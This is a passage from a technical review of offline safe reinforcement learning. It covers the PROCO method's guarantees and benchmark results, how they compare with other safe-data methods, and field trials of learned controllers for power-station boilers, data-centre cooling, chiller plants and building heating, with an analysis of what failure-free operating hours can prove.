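- There is a number of steps H such that, from any infeasible state, every sequence of H actions leads to a violation.
- For every state and action, the true dynamics are among the ensemble's predictions.

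If γ is close enough to 1, the critic then gives every action in every infeasible state a value above zero. With h set to −1 and 25 as before, that value is at least 26γᴴ − 1. The proof follows all the branches that the models predict. One branch must match reality, and because the update takes the worst case, the other branches cannot offset its violation.

The theorem does not limit how often the critic rates feasible states as infeasible. A critic that rated every state infeasible would satisfy it, and a policy trained on that critic would ignore reward.

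Xue and colleagues acknowledge that learned models rarely meet the second assumption, so they derive a weaker bound for imperfect models. If a violation is expected t steps ahead, the critic's value is at least:

(1 − γᵗ) h_min + γᵗ E[h(sₜ)] − γᵗ t K δ

Here h_min is the value of h in safe states, δ is the model's error per step, and K measures how strongly that error affects the expected violation. With K = 26, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and a violation that is certain to occur, the bound falls from 23.5 when the violation is one step ahead to 10.8 at ten steps and −1.0 at twenty. This is a reason to use short simulations and a strict cost function, which brings the first unsafe state closer.

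A third theorem states that adding PROCO to an existing method either leaves a stored state's feasibility value at least as high as before or makes it positive, however wrong the model is. The proof treats the critic's expectile as a quantile, which is not quite right. In the earlier example of two equally common actions with values of −1 and 25, the expectile was 1.6. If the 25 falls to 5, which still means danger, the expectile becomes −0.4 and the warning disappears, whereas a quantile would keep the same sign.

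The theorem also concerns value estimates, and a policy can become less safe even if those estimates do not fall. On Walker2d, cost rose from 0.00 to 2.08 when PROCO was added to LSPC, and from 0.39 to 2.83 when it was added to CAPS.

### Safer policies that do less

Overall, PROCO made all three methods much safer:

| Method with PROCO | Average reward | Average cost | Safe tasks (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
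| FISOR | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |
| CAPS | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
| LSPC | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |

However, FISOR's reward fell sharply, from 0.50 to 0.14. On seven of its 15 safe tasks, the reward was below 0.1, so the robot avoided violations largely by doing little of the task. The average cost of 0.60 still means a total cost of 6 per episode, although the aim was zero.

PROCO's best result is on the Ant Circle task, in which a four-legged robot earns reward by following a circle and must not cross a boundary on either side. FISOR's critic failed to distinguish feasible states from infeasible ones, and its policy left the region covered by the data and often crossed the boundaries. PROCO's critic classified the stored states near the boundaries as infeasible, and its policy had no violations. PROCO performed about as well as a version of FISOR trained on many additional unsafe samples.

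Xue and colleagues then removed or changed one part of PROCO at a time, with FISOR as the base:

| Version | Average reward | Average cost | Safe tasks (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |
| No simulated steps | 0.19 | 1.27 | 7 |
| No relabelling of stored data | 0.17 | 1.01 | 9 |
| No added noise in the simulation | 0.14 | 0.86 | 10 |
| No request for a strict cost function | 0.17 | 1.51 | 10 |
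| No checks on the cost function | 0.15 | 1.45 | 8 |
| All simulated steps used to train every part | 0.05 | 0.58 | 13 |

Relabelling the data without any simulation cut FISOR's cost from 10.70 to 1.27, which is 93% of the full method's improvement. Simulation without relabelling reduced the cost by about as much. Both versions use the cost function, so most of the gain evidently comes from its information about what counts as unsafe. Simulation still helps bring more tasks below the cost limit.

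Longer simulations raised the average cost from 0.87 with two simulated steps to 4.41 with five. The increase came from the navigation tasks, where the dynamics model was less accurate. The choice of language model mattered less, with a cost of 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.97 for DeepSeek R1.

PROCO also helped methods based on expected cost, but none of them was safe on more than four tasks. Average cost fell from 17.58 to 4.33 for CPQ, from 8.66 to 3.08 for BCQ with a Lagrange multiplier, and from 3.37 to 2.95 for COptiDICE.

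### Knowledge from outside the log

The other learners did not have the verbal rule or the 100 unsafe samples that PROCO used, so the comparison measures the value of that information as well as the quality of the algorithm. PROCO's results also do not come from safe data alone, since someone had to record 100 violations per task. That may be possible for speeding but not for falling down the stairs. Without the checks that use these samples and the safe data, PROCO was safe on only eight tasks.

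Restoring a small amount of unsafe data did not solve FISOR's problem. Xue and colleagues returned 10% of the deleted unsafe data, in three different random selections, and FISOR's average cost was still between 6.75 and 7.05, while PROCO's was between 0.73 and 0.76. As they restored more, PROCO's reward stayed about the same and its cost rose moderately, probably because the policy had more unsafe actions to copy. With all the unsafe data restored, PROCO was still safer than FISOR but earned less reward.

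The rule must also refer to something the robot can observe. If a vacuum cleaner has no sensor that detects stairs, no program can calculate its distance from them. PROCO does not work with camera images, because checking every image with a vision-language model would take too much computation. A human expert could write the cost function instead of the language model, and Xue and colleagues regard the model mainly as a way to save labour.

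*OSIL* (2026) learns a safety cost model from runs labelled as non-preferred. It tolerates some wrong labels, but its dataset must contain many high-reward runs as well as examples of the undesirable behaviour.

### Whether the two safe-only results conflict

The corollary of Li and colleagues guarantees safe behaviour from safe data without any such knowledge. The same reasoning covers safe-but-infeasible states, from which every continuation ends in a violation. Safe data contain no violations, so a policy that always stays within the data can never enter such a state. The methods that Xue and colleagues tested are mostly designed to keep each action close to the logged ones. This weaker requirement does not stop a policy from heading to the stairs, because every action on the way there is in the log.

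The two studies also tested different learners. Xue and colleagues used none of the algorithms for which Li and colleagues prove the corollary. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude cloning unless every run is complete, without interventions or time-outs.

The treatment of a run's last step can decide what a learner does. Suppose turning away from the stairs is worth 100, and the last logged step towards them earns 3. With γ = 0.99, the value of that last step depends on what the learner assumes comes next:

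| Assumption about the next state | Value of the last step |
|---|---|
| The run ends and nothing follows | 3 |
| The network guesses a value of 120 | 121.8 |
| A pessimistic learner assumes −100 | −96 |

This robot heads towards the stairs only because of the network's guess. Treating the cut as a true ending is also unreliable. If the robot lost a point at every step, turning away would be worth −100, and a run that ended at once would look better.

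Li and colleagues deleted the unsafe steps from the Safety-Gymnasium data, which left gaps in the runs. A pessimistic learner should avoid the step before a gap, because no logged action follows it. Xue and colleagues do not say how their learners handle such steps.

MoViL, the method in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), separates true endings from time limits. It learns a series of shrinking sets of states. A logged step supports keeping its starting state in the next set if the step has no violation and leads to a state in the current set. MoViL judges a run that reaches its time limit by the last recorded state, which is sensible if the robot was in the middle of the room. But the last state also has no cost if the owner grabbed the robot near the stairs. In a log without violations, every step would support keeping its starting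 state, so MoViL would learn that all the logged states are safe indefinitely. It met the average cost limit on all 17 tasks in the paper's tests, but it too learns from recorded violations. If the log also recorded why each run stopped, a learner could distinguish an intervention from a time limit.

The two studies also set different limits for "safe", at total costs of 34.29 and 10 per episode. The table shows the results for the 12 navigation tasks in both studies, converted to total cost. The first two rows come from Li and colleagues, and the others from Xue and colleagues.

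| Learner | Average reward | Average total cost | Tasks within 34.29 | Tasks within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 0.22 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| PSPI | 0.21 | 37 | 6 | 0 |
| CAPS | 0.22 | 38 | 4 | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.22 | 42 | 5 | 0 |
| FISOR | 0.52 | 118 | 1 | 0 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.09 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

By this measure, ATAC and PSPI did about as well as CAPS and only slightly better than cloning. The comparison is rough because the studies used separately prepared data and Li and colleagues chose the best of four settings for each task.

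The findings do not contradict each other, because the corollary does not cover the learners that Xue and colleagues tested. Neither study checked whether a safe policy could stay within its filtered datasets. On these tasks, however, pessimism alone remained far from the zero violations that are possible in theory. PROCO came much closer, but it needed outside knowledge and lost most of the reward.

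## Learning from plant records: power-station boilers and data-centre cooling

Power stations and data centres keep years of sensor records. Nearly all of these show safe, routine operation, because operators and automatic controllers hold the equipment within a narrow range. Engineers know the safety limits, such as a maximum air temperature, so a learner can calculate a cost for any state, much as PROCO does with its verbal rule. It is much harder to learn from the records which actions would lead to a breach. Policies learned from such records have still been used on real equipment, first to advise boiler operators and later to control a data centre's cooling directly.

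### DeepThermal: advice for boiler operators

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that recommends settings for coal-fired power units. Most modern units already burn coal at 90% to 94% efficiency, but raising that by half a percentage point in a 600-megawatt unit would save more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

The system learns from one to two years of records of human operators running the plant with semi-automatic controls. With one record every 20 to 30 seconds, this gave 1 to 2 million records. Zhan and colleagues left out older records because equipment wears and changes. They started with more than 800 sensors and about 100 control settings, and merged related ones into 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 actions.

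The reward is mostly for combustion efficiency and partly for lower nitrogen oxide emissions. A separate cost combines breaches of the limits on load, internal pressure and temperature, weighted by expert opinion. A Lagrange multiplier keeps the estimated cost under its limit.

DeepThermal also learns a simulator, a neural network that follows the process from the coal mills through the burner to the steam circuit. The simulator lets the policy try settings the operators never used, but its predictions are least reliable there. DeepThermal therefore applies two filters:

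- The sensitivity filter adds small random changes to the simulator's input. If the prediction changes a lot, DeepThermal discards the simulated step.
- The density filter estimates how common the state and action are in the records. Uncommon steps remain in the training data, but with a lower reward.

The second filter uses this formula:

reward used = simulated reward / (1 + κ × shortfall)

The shortfall is how far the estimated density lies below a cut-off. With κ = 5 and a shortfall of 0.2, the formula halves the reward but leaves the cost unchanged. If the simulator was trained on few breaches and predicts zero cost for a dangerous setting, the policy loses some reward there, but the cost critic gives no signal that the setting is dangerous.

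The operators are the main safeguard. DeepThermal displays its recommended values below the current ones and highlights large differences. An operator then decides whether to change anything.

Zhan and colleagues report six tests at two power stations, Nanning and Langfang, each lasting about one to two hours. Combustion efficiency rose by 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. These figures compare the highest efficiency during a test with the value at its start, which exaggerates the gain if efficiency fluctuates anyway. Other measurements also improved. In one Langfang test, the carbon left in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%. But no parallel run shows what the operators could have achieved in the same hours without the advice.

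The system went into use at four plants, and Zhan and colleagues report safe operation at all of them. This result reflects both the policy and the operators, who could reject its recommendations. The paper does not state how often they did so, so we cannot tell whether the policy would have been safe alone.

### A cooling policy with direct control

Zhan later led another team that let a policy control equipment without an operator approving each action. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the policy in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China, as reported in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The rooms have 11 and 10 air-cooling units, which use cold water to cool the air and fans to blow it towards the servers. Every five minutes, the policy sets the fan speed and water valve of each unit under its control.

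The records cover 20 months in Room A (about 180,000 samples) and 15 months in Room B (about 140,000). Each sample has just over 100 state and action variables. Conventional PID controllers ran the units throughout. A PID controller adjusts a setting according to the gap between a measured value and its target. Operators rarely changed the targets, so the records contain only a narrow range of fan speeds and valve openings.

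The main constraint is that the air in the cold aisles, from which the servers draw their cooling air, must stay below 25 °C. Unlike DeepThermal, this system has no cost critic. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for each temperature sensor:

penalty = β × ln(1 + exp(T − 25))

With β = 1, the penalty is 0.13 at 23 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 2.13 at 27 °C. It starts below the limit and rises past it without a jump, so a large enough energy saving could outweigh a breach. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may not ensure safety in some special conditions.

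Most of the potential saving comes from the fans, whose power use grows with the cube of their speed. Slowing a fan from 80% to 70% cuts its power by a third. The learned policy tends to run the fans more slowly and open the water valves slightly wider.

To generalise from narrow data, the system uses a neural network that links each sensor to nearby sensors and cooling units. One part of the model predicts how the room's state will change, and another predicts the change in reverse. The two predictions should be equal and opposite. Policy training then maximises:

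scaled Q − (policy's action − logged action)² − mismatch between the two predictions

The second term keeps the policy's actions close to the recorded ones, as in TD3+BC. The third discourages actions for which the model's two predictions are inconsistent. This check can miss errors, because both predictions come from the same data and can be wrong in the same way.

The system also averages the policy's last five outputs before sending a command, which prevents jerky control but delays the response to an emergency. If the policy raises a fan speed from 50% to 100%, the first command is only 60%, and the command takes another 20 minutes to reach 100%. In *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class*, Cheng, Hou and colleagues (2026), members of the same group, proposed building smoothness into training. They train a policy to match how fast the logged actions change as well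 as the actions themselves, but they tested this only in simulation.

### Savings in the two server rooms

The data-centre operator first allowed the policy to control four cooling units per room, then six, and finally all of them. The table shows the main comparisons with PID control. The saving is the reduction in the ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers' energy use.

| Units under the policy | Room A: hours | Room A: saving | Room B: hours | Room B: saving |
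|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.5 | 15–18% | 21.5 | 14% |
| 6 | 143.5 | 16% | 143.5 | 16% |
| All | 24 | 21% | 55 | 20% |

Zhan and colleagues report more than 2,000 hours of operation in 2024 without a breach of any safety or operating limit. This total includes a 14-day run with four units in Room B, followed by 14 days of PID control. The policy used less energy than PID control at every level of server load.

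The savings look real, but their exact size is less certain. The PID figures in the main comparison come from 14 hours per room in early May, while the policy controlled all the units only in October and November. Zhan and colleagues also compared energy use just before and after the policy took over all the units, when server load and water temperature were steady, and again found a clear drop. The percentages cover only the units in the server rooms, not the chillers and pumps that supply the cold water. The pumps' speed and the water temperature stayed about the same, so the policy probably did not shift the energy use to that equipment.

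It is less clear how much of the saving required reinforcement learning, because the production trial compared the policy only with the existing PID controllers, which operators had set cautiously. An engineer might have saved some of the same energy by lowering the fan speeds.

Zhan and colleagues compared more methods in a small test room with 22 servers, one cooling unit and a stricter limit of 22 °C. They ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads. CQL and an earlier cooling algorithm, CCA, both let the cold aisle exceed the limit, while the new method never did. CCA is based on DDPG, the algorithm that failed on the stored Hopper data. CCA also learned from a fixed log, and it too failed, this time on real equipment. The test room's records were more varied than the data centre's, which should have made learning easier.

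The PID controllers were also a safeguard in the production trial. When the policy controlled four or six units, the others stayed under PID control and could respond if the room warmed up. Zhan and colleagues do not describe an automatic switch back to PID control for the units under the policy. The runs with every unit under the policy are therefore the best evidence about the policy itself, but they lasted only about 79 hours in total.

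### How much 2,000 clean hours can prove

Suppose a failure has the same probability p in every hour, and the hours are independent. The probability of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. For 2,000 hours, the bound is 0.0015 per hour, or about one failure in 670 hours. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trial cannot rule out that the policy would overheat a room about 13 times a year.

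| Record without a failure | Hours | Failure rate it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| All units under the policy, both rooms | 79 | One in 26 hours |
| 14-day run with four units | 336 | One in 112 hours |
| Whole data-centre trial | 2,000 | One in 670 hours |
| Three years of continuous operation | 26,280 | One a year |

The six boiler tests lasted about eight hours in total, so by themselves they could not rule out a failure every three hours or so, even with operators checking the advice.

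The assumption that hours are independent and similar is also doubtful. Cooling failures are likely to follow events such as a heatwave, a broken chiller or a sudden rise in server load, and a thousand hours without such events are little evidence of how the policy would handle them. Zhan and colleagues show one case in which the load on a server rack dropped and rose sharply, and the policy adjusted promptly while a PID controller hardly reacted. Even ten such events without a failure would leave an upper bound of 26% on the chance of failure per event. The paper reports no test with a failed chiller or cooling unit.

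Zhan and colleagues do not report how often the temperature exceeded the limit under PID control, which would be a useful comparison. The records cover about 14,600 hours of PID control in Room A and 11,000 in Room B.

### Chiller plants on alternate days

An earlier trial had a stronger comparison. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a learned controller on the chiller plants of a university and a large commercial building. They alternated it daily with the existing rule-based controller for three months at each site, excluded the first two hours after each change, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, even though engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand.

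The plants' records were a poor basis for learning because the rule-based controller always responded to the same conditions in the same way, and many of its settings never changed. A model trained on these records often predicted energy use from the state alone. Its predictions fitted the records well but were useless for choosing an action. Luo and colleagues detected this by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted effect matched what engineers expected. They also favoured data from the learned controller's own operation and retrained the controller every day, so the learning was not purely offline.

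At each step, the agent considered about 100,000 combinations of settings. It discarded those whose predicted sensor readings, plus a margin for uncertainty, would breach a limit. The building's management system then checked the chosen action and could change it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the agent returned control to the rule-based system when it had no safe action.

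The learned controller still breached limits, at a rate comparable to the rule-based controller's. Some limits were too tight for either controller to meet. This comparison is more informative than a record without breaches alone, because it shows how the learned controller performs relative to accepted practice. But it measures the controller together with its safeguards, and the trials took place between the hottest and coldest seasons. The energy savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment had little spare capacity.

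### Wrong causes, and a policy that did worse

Records from a working controller can also make an effect look like a cause. A thermostat opens the cold-water valve when a room is hot, so open valves and hot rooms appear together in the log. A model trained on this log may predict that opening the valve heats the room.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in the development of a cooling controller for hotels. The first version of the controller learned in a simulator that looked up similar situations in the building's records. On some units, the simulator reproduced the link between hot rooms and open valves instead of the valve's real effect. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use fell as the valve opened, or rose as it closed, although energy use and valve opening rose and fell together in the raw data.

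The second version learns directly from recorded steps. Without a term to keep it near an existing policy, its valve settings drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from those of the building's controller, so Ali and colleagues added such a term. Fixed rules also limit each valve movement to 10 percentage points per five-minute step, whatever the policy outputs.

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for building control had applied it in a real building. It also describes a policy, trained in a simulator, that controlled a real building for a two-month cooling season. The policy kept temperatures 68% closer to target than the best rule-based controller, without using more energy.

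In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) analyse a policy that controlled a heating network in a German research factory. The network had two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. The policy learned in a physics-based simulator calibrated with plant data, not directly from logs. It outperformed the existing rules over 90 simulated days but did worse than them in a three-day trial at the factory.

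| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: policy | Factory: rules | Factory: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Deviation below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

The simulator had seemed reasonably accurate, with errors of 5% to 6% in total gas and electrical energy over a two-day check, but it did not reliably predict how well the policy would heat the factory. Automatic rules were set to take over whenever the heat store left its permitted temperature range, then return control to the policy. The plant ran stably partly because of these rules, so the result does not show that the policy could have run it alone.

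Ali and colleagues take a more gradual approach. Since September 2026, their first controller has run in shadow mode on 104 hotel units, receiving live readings and recommending valve settings that the building does not carry out. They argue that replaying old records can show how a policy relates to the data, and shadow mode can show whether its advice is sensible, but only active control can show its effect on comfort and energy use. Shadow mode has already exposed a gap in the records, which showed the fans in the room units as always on, although they were off in 23% of the live readings.
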